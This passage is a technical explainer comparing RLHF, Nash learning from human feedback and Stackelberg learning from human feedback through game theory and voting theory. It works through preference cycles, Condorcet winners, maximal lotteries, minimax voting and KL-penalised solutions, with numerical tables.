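The penalty slightly lowers the policy's guaranteed win rate. At τ = 0.1 with the even reference, an opponent who always gives A wins 52.5 per cent of the time. As τ shrinks, the mix approaches the unpenalised solution. Holliday, Lesnikowski and Maura-Rivero prove in *An Axiomatic Analysis of DPO and NLHF as Reference-Dependent Probabilistic Voting Rules* (2026) that any limit it reaches is a solution to the unpenalised game. Real reference policies can be far more lopsided than the ones in the table. For one prompt with four candidate responses, Holliday and colleagues found that the base model Qwen2.5-7B put 96 per cent of the probability on one response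 and less than a billionth on another.

With a strong penalty and an even reference, B is very slightly more probable than A, as in RLHF. The policy then stays so close to the reference that a response's win rate against the policy is nearly its average win rate against the reference, which is what RLHF's scores track. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) proves the related result that the NLHF solution is close to an RLHF solution when pairwise preferences are nearly the difference between two scores. So NLHF is worth the extra trouble mainly when preferences have a substantial cyclic part.

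### When the equilibrium has to mix

A preference cycle does not always lead to a mixed equilibrium. Suppose there is a fourth response, D, that 51 per cent of annotators prefer to each of A, B and C. The cycle among A, B and C remains, but D is a Condorcet winner, so the unpenalised equilibrium policy always gives D.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, show that if no two responses tie, an equilibrium in single responses exists exactly when there is a Condorcet winner, and it is then the only equilibrium. Because the value of the game is one half, a single response that forms an equilibrium must win at least half the time against every other response, and without ties that makes it a Condorcet winner. Conversely, if there is a Condorcet winner, any policy that sometimes gives another response wins less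 than half the time against the Condorcet winner, so it cannot be an equilibrium policy.

Liu and colleagues also work out which responses can appear in a mixture. The responses divide into tiers, where each tier is a single response or a cycle, and every response in a higher tier beats every response in a lower one by majority. The equilibrium uses only the top tier, so a Condorcet loser never appears. If the top tier has three responses, all three appear, but with four or more some may be left out.

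How often there is no Condorcet winner depends on the model of annotators. With three responses, Liu and colleagues find by simulation that about 6 per cent of the ways to divide annotators among the six possible rankings produce a cycle. For more than three responses, they assume that each annotator builds a ranking by drawing responses one at a time, with probabilities proportional to fixed weights. Under this model, the probability that a Condorcet winner exists falls roughly as 1/√n with three annotators, where n is the number of responses, and almost as fast as 1/n with many annotators.

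They conclude that NLHF will usually give varied outputs and so preserve minority preferences. The claim about varied outputs assumes that no response's weight is more than a fixed multiple of another's. With three annotators and a ratio of 10 between the largest and smallest weights, their upper bound contains a factor of 64 million, so it is informative only when the number of possible responses is enormous. Language does allow that many responses, but most of them are bad answers, which makes the ratio larger still. The claim about minority preferences is doubtful even when the equilibrium mixes responses, because its probabilities do not reflect how many people favour each one. If 51 per cent of annotators rank one response first, the equilibrium policy always gives that response, whatever the other 49 per cent prefer.

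### An older rule for voting

Voting theorists knew this solution long before anyone trained a language model. Germain Kreweras proposed it in 1965, and Peter Fishburn found it independently in 1984 and studied it in more detail, as *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) recounts. They were choosing among candidates by lottery. For candidates x and y, let the margin m(x, y) be the share of voters who prefer x to y minus the share who prefer y to x. A lottery π is maximal if

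Σ π(x) π′(y) m(x, y) ≥ 0 for every other lottery π′, summed over all pairs (x, y).

When every voter prefers either x or y, m(x, y) = 2p(x ≻ y) − 1, so π meets the condition if it wins at least half the time against every π′. The maximal lotteries are therefore exactly the unpenalised NLHF solutions. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) uses the same rule to rank AI agents, with the margins as payoffs in a zero-sum game. Machine learning researchers also call the solution the von Neumann winner, a name Miroslav Dudík and colleagues gave it in 2015. *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* (2023) defines the von Neumann winner as a policy that forms a symmetric equilibrium with itself, and identifies it with the maximal lottery.

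The connection to maximal lotteries is an argument for NLHF, because they are the only rule that satisfies both of these consistency conditions. First, if two separate electorates would both choose the same lottery, the combined electorate should choose it too. Second, adding near-copies of a candidate should not affect the other candidates' chances.

Near-copies matter for language models, which can phrase the same answer in many ways. Suppose the running example gains a paraphrase of B that annotators rate exactly like B. In the maximal lottery, A's probability stays at 0.5 and C's at 0.3, and the two versions of B share the remaining 0.2. Under RLHF with evenly sampled pairs, A's win rates now sum to 1.70 and B's to 1.60, so adding the paraphrase switches the trained policy from B to A.

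### The case for the Nash solution

No other policy is preferred to π* on average. When every response loses by majority to some other response, as in the running example, no single response has this property. The solution also does not depend on which pairs the annotators compared, provided the preference model is accurate. Munos and colleagues point out that developers who alternate between training a policy and collecting new comparisons can keep and extend a preference model, whereas they would have to refit a reward model as the policy's responses change.

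They also argue that the Nash solution responds more smoothly to changes in the population. If the shares in the running example move from 40, 35 and 25 per cent to 42, 33 and 25, RLHF switches from always giving B to always giving A, while the equilibrium only moves from 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 to 0.5, 0.16 and 0.34. But the equilibrium can also change abruptly. If the share that prefers D to each of its rivals drops from 51 to 49 per cent, D's probability falls from 1 to 0.

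Small experiments support the contrast with RLHF. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports training language models on a population whose preferences among three colours form a cycle. The method based on maximal lotteries produced each colour about a third of the time, while RLHF converged to one arbitrary colour.

*Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) extends the two-player game by replacing the single opponent with a population of policies, which may include earlier versions of the model. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) adapts the two-player game to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, and reports better alignment with human preferences than earlier preference-based methods.

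### The case against

A response can become more probable because annotators like it less. Suppose 5 per cent of annotators, all from the group that ranks the responses A-B-C, move B from second place to last. The share who prefer B to C falls from 0.75 to 0.70 and the other two comparisons stay the same, yet the equilibrium probability of B rises from 0.20 to 0.22. The equilibrium includes B because B beats C, and when B beats C by a smaller margin, it takes more B to offset C.

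Holliday and colleagues prove that, when annotators give strict rankings, NLHF avoids this perversity only if τ is at least 1/8. Munos and colleagues used τ = 0.008 in their reported experiments. Holliday and colleagues also tested NLHF on CoVal, an OpenAI dataset in which about 17 annotators rank four responses to each prompt. Among the prompts where a single annotator could noticeably change the outcome, about 5 per cent showed the problem at τ = 0.01 and none did at τ = 0.1. They do not think this is reason enough to reject NLHF, but they doubt that the consistency conditions behind maximal lotteries are more compelling than the condition NLHF breaks.

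Their findings on training in stages are more worrying for developers. If a developer trains on one set of annotators and then uses the result as the reference policy for a second set, the order of the sets can affect the final policy. The order has no effect in direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common variant of RLHF without a separate reward model, because each dataset multiplies the reference probabilities by factors that depend only on that dataset. In NLHF, the factor exp(p(y ≻ π*) / τ) also depends on the equilibrium, and hence on the reference policy. At τ = 0.01, at least 18 per cent of the CoVal prompts had some split of the annotators for which the order noticeably changed the result. In one case, the final policy always gave the fourth response under one order and the second under the other.

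NLHF optimizes a policy against the worst possible opponent, which a deployed model may never face. Koriyama and Liang doubt that this pessimistic objective is always appropriate for fine-tuning.

Horwitz and colleagues make nearly the opposite criticism, that NLHF is not cautious enough because it optimizes only the average win rate. A policy that usually wins but occasionally produces a terrible response can have the same average as one that never does. They replace the average with a measure that gives bad outcomes more weight, and report better safety results with no statistically significant loss in overall win rate.

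Pásztor and colleagues object to the randomness, which is a drawback wherever users need consistent answers. In the running example, two people who ask the same question get different responses 62 per cent of the time. Three users in ten receive C, although 75 per cent of annotators prefer B to it. The guarantee of one half applies to the mix as a whole, but each user receives only one response from it.

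## When the second player sees the actual response

In Stackelberg learning from human feedback (SLHF), which Pásztor and colleagues presented at ICLR in 2026, the leader draws a response y from its policy π. The follower reads the prompt and y, then draws its own response y′, and an annotator or a preference model picks one of the two. In NLHF, an opponent may know a policy's probabilities, but it never sees which response the policy has drawn.

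The follower's strategy is therefore a rule, ω(y′ | y), which gives the probability of each reply y′ to each response y. A language model that receives a draft and an instruction to improve it is a rule of this kind. With a KL penalty for each player, the objective for a single prompt is

max over π of min over ω of Σ π(y) [Σ ω(y′ | y) p(y ≻ y′) + τ_F KL(ω(· | y), ω₀(· | y))] − τ_L KL(π, π₀).

The outer sum runs over the leader's responses y and the inner sum over the follower's replies y′. The reference rule ω₀ is usually how the initial model revises a draft. The follower's penalty has a plus sign because the follower minimises the objective. The problem can be solved separately for each prompt.

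The follower sees one response, y, drawn from the leader's policy. It doesn't need to know the probabilities behind that draw, because the annotator's choice depends only on y and the follower's reply, y′. Garrido-Merchán writes that a leader whose policy the follower cannot observe is not a leader. The SLHF leader barely qualifies under that definition, but the name matters less than what the follower knows when it replies.

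### Why the leader does not randomise

Without penalties, the follower answers y with whichever response annotators most often prefer to y. That holds the leader to y's guaranteed win rate,

m(y) = min over y′ of p(y ≻ y′).

If the leader randomises, it gets only an average of these worst cases, so it may as well give the response with the largest m(y) every time. The same is true in any constant-sum game in which the follower sees the move. Pásztor and colleagues call this folklore and include a short proof. Bai, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Learning of Stackelberg Equilibria in General-Sum Games*, make the same observation about any game in which the follower sees the leader's action. With a KL penalty the leader does randomise, but only to stay close to its reference policy.

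The follower can always copy the leader's response, so m(y) is never above 0.5. It equals 0.5 only if no other response beats y by majority. If there is a Condorcet winner, the leader chooses it, the follower can do no better than copy it, and SLHF agrees with NLHF. The two methods differ when every response loses by majority to some other response.

In the running example, the follower's best reply to A is C, and annotators prefer A to C 40 per cent of the time. The best reply to B is A, against which they prefer B 35 per cent of the time, and the best reply to C is B, against which they prefer C 25 per cent of the time. The leader therefore gives A, the follower answers with C, and annotators prefer the follower's response 60 per cent of the time.

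Only the group that ranks A first prefers A to C, so A's guaranteed win rate is that group's share of the population, 40 per cent. The guaranteed win rates of B and C are likewise the shares of the groups that rank them first. The leader therefore chooses A, the favourite of the largest group, whereas RLHF chooses B for its broad support.

The next table compares the guaranteed win rates of three policies in the two games.

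| Leader's policy | Follower sees only the probabilities | Follower sees the response |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Always B | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | 0.50 | 0.345 |

A policy that always gives the same response does equally well in both games, since anyone who knows its probabilities knows its response. The Nash mix guarantees 0.50 only if the follower can't see which response was drawn. If the follower sees each response before replying, the mix guarantees only 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.35 + 0.3 × 0.25 = 0.345, which is worse than always giving B. The best the leader can guarantee falls from 0.50 to 0.40. The drop is larger in rock-paper-scissors, where a player whose move is seen first can always be beaten.

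The leader gives every user the same answer. To choose it, the leader judges each answer only by its lowest win rate against any alternative, so A's win rate of 0.65 over B doesn't affect the choice.

A small change in the shares can also change the leader's choice completely. If the shares were 37, 38 and 25 per cent instead of 40, 35 and 25, the leader would always give B. Its guarantee would fall only from 0.40 to 0.38, but every user would get a different answer from before.

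### Errors in the preference function

A trainer has only an estimate of p, but small errors in it have a limited effect on SLHF. If every estimated preference is within ε of its true value, so is every estimated m(y), and the response with the highest estimated guarantee has a true guarantee at most 2ε below the best available. In the running example, A leads B by 0.05, so errors smaller than 0.025 can't change the leader's choice.

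Leaders in general-sum games have no such protection. Bai and colleagues construct pairs of games in which the follower is almost indifferent between two replies, one of which gives the leader 1 and the other 0. The two games in a pair differ only in which reply the follower slightly prefers. However many noisy samples are available, this preference can be so slight that every learning algorithm, on at least one of the two games, has at least a one in three chance of choosing a commitment worth 0.5 less than the best one. In a constant-sum game, two replies that are nearly equal for the follower are also nearly equal for the leader, so mistaking one for the other barely lowers the leader's payoff.

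This protects the leader only against small errors. A preference model that is badly wrong about one pair can change m(y) a lot, because m(y) depends on a single comparison and the follower is trained to look for such comparisons.

### Users who ask again

Besides using the follower to train the leader, Pásztor and colleagues intend it to supply another answer when a user dislikes the first and asks again. In the example, the follower responds to A with C, to C with B, and to B with A. If the follower then receives its own replies, a user who starts with the leader's response has seen all three after two more requests.

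They work this out for three groups of equal size, where the Nash mix is one third each. Drawing repeatedly from that mix gives a user their favourite within two draws 56 per cent of the time and within three draws 70 per cent. With the leader and follower, the figures are 67 and 100 per cent. For the shares in the running example, the percentages of users who have seen their favourite are as follows.

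| Responses seen | Repeated draws from the Nash mix | Leader, then follower |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.5 | 40 |
| 2 | 55 | 65 |
| 3 | 69 | 100 |

Much of the advantage comes from not repeating responses. A model that drew from the Nash mix but skipped responses it had already given would also show all three in three draws. The follower's order also isn't the best for this purpose, since showing B after A would bring the share of satisfied users to 75 per cent, against 65 per cent for C. The follower offers C because everyone who would rather not have A prefers C to it, including the 35 per cent who would have liked B even more. It has learned to improve on the last response for as many people as possible, which is slightly different from finding each person's favourite.

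### Information, not timing

The order of play does not explain why SLHF gives a different answer from NLHF. The earlier sections showed that the leader loses nothing by moving first in a constant-sum game if the follower sees only the probabilities. The order of play can also be removed from SLHF without changing its solution.

Suppose both players seal their strategies in envelopes. The leader writes its policy, and the follower writes a complete rule for replying, such as "C in reply to A, A in reply to B, B in reply to C". A referee opens both envelopes at once, draws a response from the leader's policy, looks up the follower's reply and shows the pair to an annotator. Neither player has moved first, but the leader's best policy is still "always A", and it still gets 0.40.

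With three responses, there are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 such deterministic rules. NLHF allows only the three that give the same reply to every response, and mixtures of them. Here are the leader's win rates against these rules and against the follower's rule in SLHF.

| Follower's rule | Leader gives A | Leader gives B | Leader gives C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Always B | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
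| Always C | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| C to A, A to B, B to C | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The last row combines the lowest entry from each column. A follower who can use that rule no longer has to guess, so the leader gains nothing by mixing. SLHF is therefore a simultaneous game in which the follower has a larger set of strategies, and its solution is a Nash equilibrium of that game.

The general argument relies on the objective being concave in the leader's policy π and convex in the follower's rule ω. For a fixed ω, every term is linear in π except −τ_L KL(π, π₀), which is concave. For a fixed π, the win rate is linear in ω and the follower's penalty is convex. With finitely many responses, both sets of strategies are also closed, bounded and convex. Maurice Sion's 1958 generalisation of the minimax theorem then implies that the order of maximising over π and minimising over ω doesn't affect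 the value.

*Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (Formenti, Agrawal and Garg, 2026) uses this to prove that some pair (π*, ω*) is both a Nash equilibrium and a solution to the leader-follower game. The paper studies a different game, in which two language models search for comparisons on which a set of preference models disagree, but the theorem covers any payoff that depends on the prompt and the two responses.

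Without penalties, the value in the running example therefore depends on what information the follower can use when replying, not on who commits first.

| Who commits to a strategy first | Reply cannot depend on the response | Reply can depend on the response |
|---|---|---|
| Leader | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Follower | 0.50 | 0.40 |

If the leader always gives A, the follower's replies to B and C are never used, so a follower that answered B with C would still be best-responding to the leader's policy. That pair of policies isn't a Nash equilibrium, because the leader could switch to B and win 75 per cent of the time. For the equivalence to hold, the follower's rule must also leave the leader unable to gain by switching to a response it doesn't give. Replying as well as possible to every response is enough. KL penalties ensure this as long as the reference policy gives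 every response some probability, because the penalised leader then does so too, and every reply affects the follower's payoff.

We can also keep the order of play fixed and vary what the follower sees. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (2014) studies a defender that commits to a distribution over its resources, which the attacker then observes with some fixed probability. If the players were two policies competing for an annotator's choice, that probability would make no difference, because at the equilibrium the follower gains nothing from seeing the leader's distribution, but it would matter whether the follower sees the response itself.

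Suppose the follower sees the leader's response with probability q, and otherwise replies knowing only the leader's probability of giving each response. The leader doesn't know in advance whether the follower will see its response. As q rises, the leader's best policy in the running example changes twice.

| Probability q that the follower reads the response | Leader's best policy | Guaranteed win rate |
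|---|---|---|
| Below 0.4 | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | 0.50 − 0.155q |
| Between 0.4 and 0.875 | A 80%, B 20% | 0.47 − 0.08q |
| Above 0.875 | Always A | 0.40 |

The leader moves first in every row. C drops out of the mix before B because the leader does worst when the second player sees C.

This equivalence applies to policies written out as tables of probabilities. Pásztor and colleagues note that the concave-convex shape may be lost when the policies are neural networks and training adjusts their weights. Which player learns faster may then affect where training ends up, although it does not affect the equilibrium defined here.

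### The solution with KL penalties

The penalised game has an explicit solution, which one finds by working backwards from the follower. Take a response y and define

s(y) = −τ_F log Σ ω₀(y′ | y) exp(−p(y ≻ y′)/τ_F), summed over the replies y′,

ω*(y′ | y) proportional to ω₀(y′ | y) exp(−p(y ≻ y′)/τ_F).

Taking the logarithm of the second formula and averaging it over any rule ω gives

Σ ω(y′ | y) p(y ≻ y′) + τ_F KL(ω(· | y), ω₀(· | y)) = s(y) + τ_F KL(ω(· | y), ω*(· | y)).

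The follower tries to minimise the left side. On the right, s(y) doesn't depend on ω, and the KL divergence is zero when ω equals ω* and positive otherwise. So ω* is the follower's only best reply, which leaves the leader with s(y). Since p(y′ ≻ y) = 1 − p(y ≻ y′), the follower's formula is the RLHF solution with the probability of beating y as the score.

The leader now has a score for each response and a penalty for leaving its reference policy, which is again the RLHF problem. It maximises Σ π(y) s(y) − τ_L KL(π, π₀), and the only solution is

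π*(y) proportional to π₀(y) exp(s(y)/τ_L).

Unlike the equation for the Nash solution, this one has π* on only one side, because the follower's best reply to y doesn't depend on how often the leader gives y. One can therefore compute ω*, then s, then π* directly.

Theorem 4.2 of Formenti and colleagues gives these formulas for a general payoff. They write the leader's side as a cost to minimise. If the payoff is p(y′ ≻ y), the cost of y is 1 − s(y), so the resulting policy is the same.

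The appendix to the SLHF paper uses a different score for the leader. Pásztor and colleagues derive the same follower but score y by its win rate against that follower, Σ ω*(y′ | y) p(y ≻ y′). This omits the term τ_F KL(ω*(· | y), ω₀(· | y)), which is in their objective and varies with y. Their proof that the solution is unique still holds, because it needs only some fixed score for each response, but the omission can change the solution.

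The scores below are for τ_F = 0.5 and a follower whose reference policy picks A, B and C a third of the time each, whatever the leader's response.

| Response | Win rate against the follower | Follower's penalty | Full score s(y) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.496 | 0.010 | 0.506 |
| B | 0.483 | 0.025 | 0.507 |
| C | 0.405 | 0.023 | 0.428 |

The appendix's score ranks A first, while the full score ranks B slightly ahead. The follower has to move further from its reference to exploit B, and the stated objective credits the leader for that. If the leader's reference is also even and τ_L is 0.01, the leader gives A 48 per cent of the time and B 52 per cent under the full formula, compared with 79 and 21 per cent under the appendix's formula.

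A leader that cares about its win rate and its own penalty, but not the follower's penalty, should use the shorter score. But that game isn't constant-sum, and it isn't the one in the objective. The difference between the two scores is small when τ_F is small and disappears when there is no penalty.

### Between the average and the worst case

The score s(y) is a soft minimum. It is never below the worst case m(y), and it approaches m(y) as τ_F shrinks. As τ_F grows, the follower stays closer to its reference, and s(y) approaches y's average win rate against ω₀. The table gives the scores for the same even reference.

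| Follower's penalty τ_F | A | B | C | First place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very strong | 0.517 | 0.533 | 0.450 | B |
| 1 | 0.511 | 0.520 | 0.439 | B |
| 0.5 | 0.506 | 0.507 | 0.428 | B |
| 0.3 | 0.500 | 0.492 | 0.412 | A |
| 0.1 | 0.473 | 0.438 | 0.349 | A |
| None | 0.400 | 0.350 | 0.250 | A |

The top row of the table has the same order that RLHF finds from evenly sampled comparisons, and the bottom row has the unpenalised SLHF order. A replaces B in first place at a penalty of about 0.47, or about 0.96 with the appendix's score. Setting τ_F therefore determines how much weight the leader gives to its worst comparison, as well as how far the follower may drift.

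An approximation shows what decides the matter. When τ_F is large,

s(y) ≈ average win rate − (variance of the win rates) / (2τ_F),

where both the average and the variance are over replies drawn from ω₀. B has the higher average, 0.533 against 0.517, but its win rates of 0.35, 0.50 and 0.75 are more spread out than A's 0.50, 0.65 and 0.40. The variances are 0.027 and 0.011. The approximation puts the change of lead at τ_F = 0.5, close to the true figure.

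Outside preference learning, Ortega and Braun (2012) use the same expression in *Free Energy and the Generalized Optimality Equations for Sequential Decision Making* to unify the rules for evaluating a decision tree. One setting of its parameter gives the average, used for chance events such as a dice roll. The two extremes give the maximum, used for one's own moves, and the minimum, used for an opponent's. In their terms, a penalised follower falls between a chance event and an opponent.

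Ortega and Braun also read the parameter, which is 1/τ_F here, as the number of options a player samples before taking the best. This reading is suggestive but only approximate. A's win rate would be 0.46 against a follower that drew two replies from the even reference and kept the better one, but it is 0.496 against the penalised follower at τ_F = 0.5. Their proof shows that the two kinds of player converge as the number of samples grows, but by then both almost always find the best option.

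For a language model, the reference rule ω₀ is far from uniform and depends on the draft. When the penalty is strong, the leader's score is how often its response beats the initial model's revisions of it, so the leader may avoid a good draft that the initial model is good at improving. If ω₀ ignores the draft, the score is an ordinary win rate against a fixed policy.

The reference policy also determines which weaknesses the follower can exploit. Always giving the reply y′ would incur a penalty of τ_F log(1/ω₀(y′ | y)). Suppose the reference policy produces a very strong reply one time in a million. At τ_F = 0.001, the value that Pásztor and colleagues settled on in their main comparison, the penalty for using that reply every time is 0.014, and the follower will use it if it lowers the leader's win rate by more than that. At τ_F = 0.1 the penalty is 1.4, which is more than any possible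 change in a win rate, so the leader can ignore that reply.

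## Examples in which the two solutions part

Without KL penalties, the SLHF leader gives the response with the highest guaranteed win rate, while the NLHF policy is a maximal lottery. In the running example, the leader always gives A and the lottery mixes all three responses. For other populations, the two solutions coincide or differ much more.

### Populations with a Condorcet winner

If there is a Condorcet winner, both solutions give it as the first response. The Stackelberg leader chooses it because it is the only response with a guaranteed win rate of one half. The Nash policy always gives it because any policy that sometimes gives another response loses on average to an opponent who always gives the winner.

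Suppose the three groups in the running example have shares of 51, 49 and 0 per cent, so that 51 per cent of annotators rank the responses A, B, C and 49 per cent rank them B, C, A. A beats each of the other responses by 51 to 49, and both games give A to every user. RLHF with evenly sampled comparisons gives B, whose win rates sum to 1.49, against 1.02 for A. There is a good case for B, since every annotator ranks it first or second, while 49 per cent rank A last. Agreement between the two games therefore does not prove that the response is good.

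If the leader's answer A is a Condorcet winner, the follower can do no better than repeat it, so a user who dislikes A and asks for another answer gets A again.

Liu and colleagues showed that, barring ties, the Nash policy has to mix responses when there is no Condorcet winner. The Stackelberg leader still gives a single response, so the two solutions agree exactly when there is a Condorcet winner.

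### A change of one percentage point

Now let the three groups' shares be 38, 37 and 25 per cent. These are also the guaranteed win rates of A, B and C, so the leader chooses A. If one annotator in a hundred moves from the first group to the second, the shares become 37, 38 and 25 per cent and the leader chooses B.

| Shares of the three groups | Leader in SLHF | Nash mix (A, B, C) | RLHF, even sampling |
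|---|---|---|---|
| 38, 37, 25 | A | 50, 24, 26 | B |
| 37, 38, 25 | B | 50, 26, 24 | B |

The leader's guarantee is 0.38 in both rows, and it would be 0.37 if the leader kept giving A after the change. Switching from A gives every user a different answer, whereas under the Nash mix only 2 per cent of answers need to change.

A trainer working from a sample could easily misjudge which group is larger. If the true shares are 38, 37 and 25 per cent and 1,000 annotators each give a full ranking, the second group outnumbers the first in about 35 per cent of samples. Reducing that to 5 per cent takes about 20,000 annotators.

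The Nash mix is this stable only while the preferences form a cycle. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, consider two responses that are nearly tied. When support for the first rises from just under half to just over half, RLHF and NLHF both switch from always giving the second to always giving the first. The SLHF leader does the same. Any method that gives a single response must switch abruptly at some level of support.

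### A response that most annotators rank last

With four responses, the leader can choose a Condorcet loser. Suppose 45 per cent of annotators rank D first and 55 per cent rank it last. Within each group, a third rank the other responses A > B > C, a third B > C > A, and a third C > A > B.

| Share who prefer the response on the left | to A | to B | to C | to D | Guaranteed win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
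| A | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| B | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| C | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.33 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

D loses narrowly to each of the other three responses. Each of those three beats D and one other response but loses heavily to the remaining one. The leader judges each response only by its worst comparison, so it gives D to every user.

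The Nash policy gives A, B and C a third of the time each and never gives D. An opponent who gives D wins 45 per cent of the time against this mix, and one who gives A, B or C wins half the time. RLHF with evenly sampled comparisons also avoids D, because D's win rates against the other three responses sum to 1.35, while the sum for each of A, B and C is 1.55.

D is still the first choice of 45 per cent of annotators, against about 18 per cent for each of the others. If people benefit only from getting their first choice, D is the best single response. If the benefit falls in equal steps from 1 for a first choice to 0 for a last choice, D averages 0.45 and the others about 0.52. The leader's choice of D, however, depends on neither first choices nor benefits.

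The same table can come from a population in which nobody ranks D first or last. Suppose 35 per cent of annotators rank D second and 65 per cent rank it third, again with the three cyclic orders of A, B and C equally common in each group. The win rates are unchanged, and so is the leader's choice. No method that uses only pairwise win rates can distinguish the first population, where D divides opinion, from the second, where everyone ranks it in the middle.

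### One response becomes three

The first of those populations can also arise when one response splits into variants. Suppose there are only two responses, D and E, and 55 per cent of annotators prefer E. Then E is the Condorcet winner and the solution to both games. If three versions of E, called A, B and C, replace it, each still beats D by 55 to 45, but annotators disagree about which version is best, and the majority preferences among the three form a cycle. The leader now chooses D instead of E, even though no annotator has changed their mind about D.

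Voting theorists call A, B and C clones because no voter ranks another candidate between any two of them (Holliday and Pacuit, *Split Cycle*, 2020). Maximal lotteries are independent of clones (*Deviation Ratings*, 2025), so D's probability in the Nash solution is zero before and after the split.

The leader switches to D only if annotators disagree strongly enough about the variants. If a share s of annotators prefer every variant to D, then D guarantees the leader 1 − s. D is the leader's better choice if, for each variant, a share greater than s prefers some other variant. In the example, s is 55 per cent, and for each variant 67 per cent of annotators prefer another. The leader would still switch if slightly more than 30 per cent of annotators held the cyclic opinions and the rest chose between variants at random.

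Three variants can't overturn a majority of two thirds or more, because at least one of them must be the favourite variant of at least a third of the annotators, which gives it a win rate of at least one third against each of the other two. With k variants, this minimum falls to 1/k, and it occurs when the annotators divide evenly among the k cyclic orders. Eleven variants are then enough to make the leader choose a response that 90 per cent of annotators rank last, since that response guarantees a win rate of 0.10 and the best variant guarantees only 0.09.

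Annotators would more likely be almost indifferent between eleven phrasings of one answer than divide so neatly over them, which would keep the win rates between variants near one half. Exact copies do no harm, because a response wins half the time against its copy and no guaranteed win rate exceeds one half. In the running example, an exact paraphrase of B changes RLHF's choice but not the leader's. Variants are most dangerous when the original majority is small, since a 52 per cent cycle among them is enough to overturn a 51 per cent majority.

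### The minimax voting rule

The leader's rule is a voting method called minimax, or Simpson-Kramer after two of the theorists who studied it. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2023) defines minimax as choosing the alternative whose worst defeat has the smallest margin. A response with a guaranteed win rate of m loses its worst comparison by a margin of 1 − 2m, so the response with the highest guaranteed win rate has the smallest worst margin.

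They also describe the winner as the alternative that needs the fewest extra voters to become a Condorcet winner. With 300 annotators in the four-response example, D loses each comparison by 165 to 135, so 31 more annotators who rank D first would make it the Condorcet winner. A loses to C by 200 to 100, so it would need 101 more who rank it first.

Minimax has strong support when there are only three alternatives. Holliday and Pacuit prove that any method satisfying their axioms must choose a minimax winner in every three-way election. One axiom, positive involvement, says that adding a voter who ranks a winner first cannot make that winner lose. Another, near immunity to spoilers, says that if X would be the only winner without Y, and X beats Y head to head, then X must still win when Y joins and loses. Several well-known methods for resolving cycles also agree with minimax on three alternatives,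 or choose among its winners, and they would all choose A in the running example.

With three responses and no ties, minimax cannot choose a Condorcet loser, because one of the other two responses would be the Condorcet winner and minimax would choose it. Minimax can choose a Condorcet loser when there are four responses, as in the example with D.

| Property | Minimax (SLHF leader) | Maximal lotteries (NLHF) |
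|---|---|---|
| Gives the Condorcet winner if there is one | yes | yes |
| Never gives a Condorcet loser | no | yes |
| Independent of clones | no | yes |
| A response never suffers from moving up in a ranking | yes | no |
| Gives every user the same response | yes, barring ties | only with a Condorcet winner |

The fourth row favours the leader. When annotators rank a response higher, its win rates can only rise and its rivals' win rates against it can only fall, so minimax will not drop it. The Nash solution can lower its probability.

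*The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) describes a version of minimax that clones do not affect. This version ranks sets of alternatives by the strongest defeat that any outsider inflicts on any member. In the four-response example, the set of A, B and C does best because the only outsider, D, gets 45 per cent against each member. Defeats within the set do not count, so the disagreement among variants that led the leader to choose D no longer has any effect.

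### Smith consistency

In the four-response example, the Stackelberg solution also violates Smith consistency, a condition that researchers have proved for the simultaneous game. A method is Smith consistent if it gives only responses from the Smith set, the smallest group of responses whose members all beat every response outside it. Here the Smith set, which is the top tier in Liu and colleagues' account, consists of A, B and C.

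Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, ask which payoffs make the simultaneous game Smith consistent. They replace the win rate p with a payoff Ψ(p), which may be any function continuous at one half. Assuming no ties, the game is Smith consistent exactly when

Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(1/2) for every t, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(1/2) for every t below 1/2.

The first condition makes the game symmetric between the players. The win rate p and the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)) both meet the two conditions. For the game to choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one, Ψ(p) only has to be at least Ψ(1/2) when p is above 1/2 and less than Ψ(1/2) when p is below 1/2, which is a much weaker requirement.

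Like the example, the proof that symmetry is necessary uses a cycle of three responses and a fourth that loses to all of them. Under the payoff log p, which is not symmetric and penalizes heavy losses severely, A, B and C each average −0.73 (the logarithm of 0.48) against an even mix of the three. If D's win rate against them were 0.49 instead of 0.45, D would have a higher payoff than any of them, and "always D" would be an equilibrium policy for the first player. So a policy can give a Condorcet loser even if its opponent never sees its response.

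Shi and colleagues warn that this could happen in practice. Several preference models in use do not ensure that p(y ≻ y′) and p(y′ ≻ y) add up to 1, so a game built on one may not be Smith consistent even if its designers meant to use plain win rates.

The theorem applies to games in which each player chooses a distribution over responses, so it does not cover SLHF, where the follower chooses a rule for replying to the leader. The four-response example shows that no such theorem is possible for the leader's response.

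### Average benefit

A Condorcet loser may still provide more benefit on average than the other responses, because win rates do not measure how much each annotator cares. In the four-response example, suppose annotators always choose according to their rankings. If the 55 per cent who rank D last value A, B and C highly and the others hardly care, D provides almost no benefit. The Nash mix provides almost no benefit if instead the 45 per cent who rank D first value only D and the others hardly care. Either solution can therefore be arbitrarily far from the best response.

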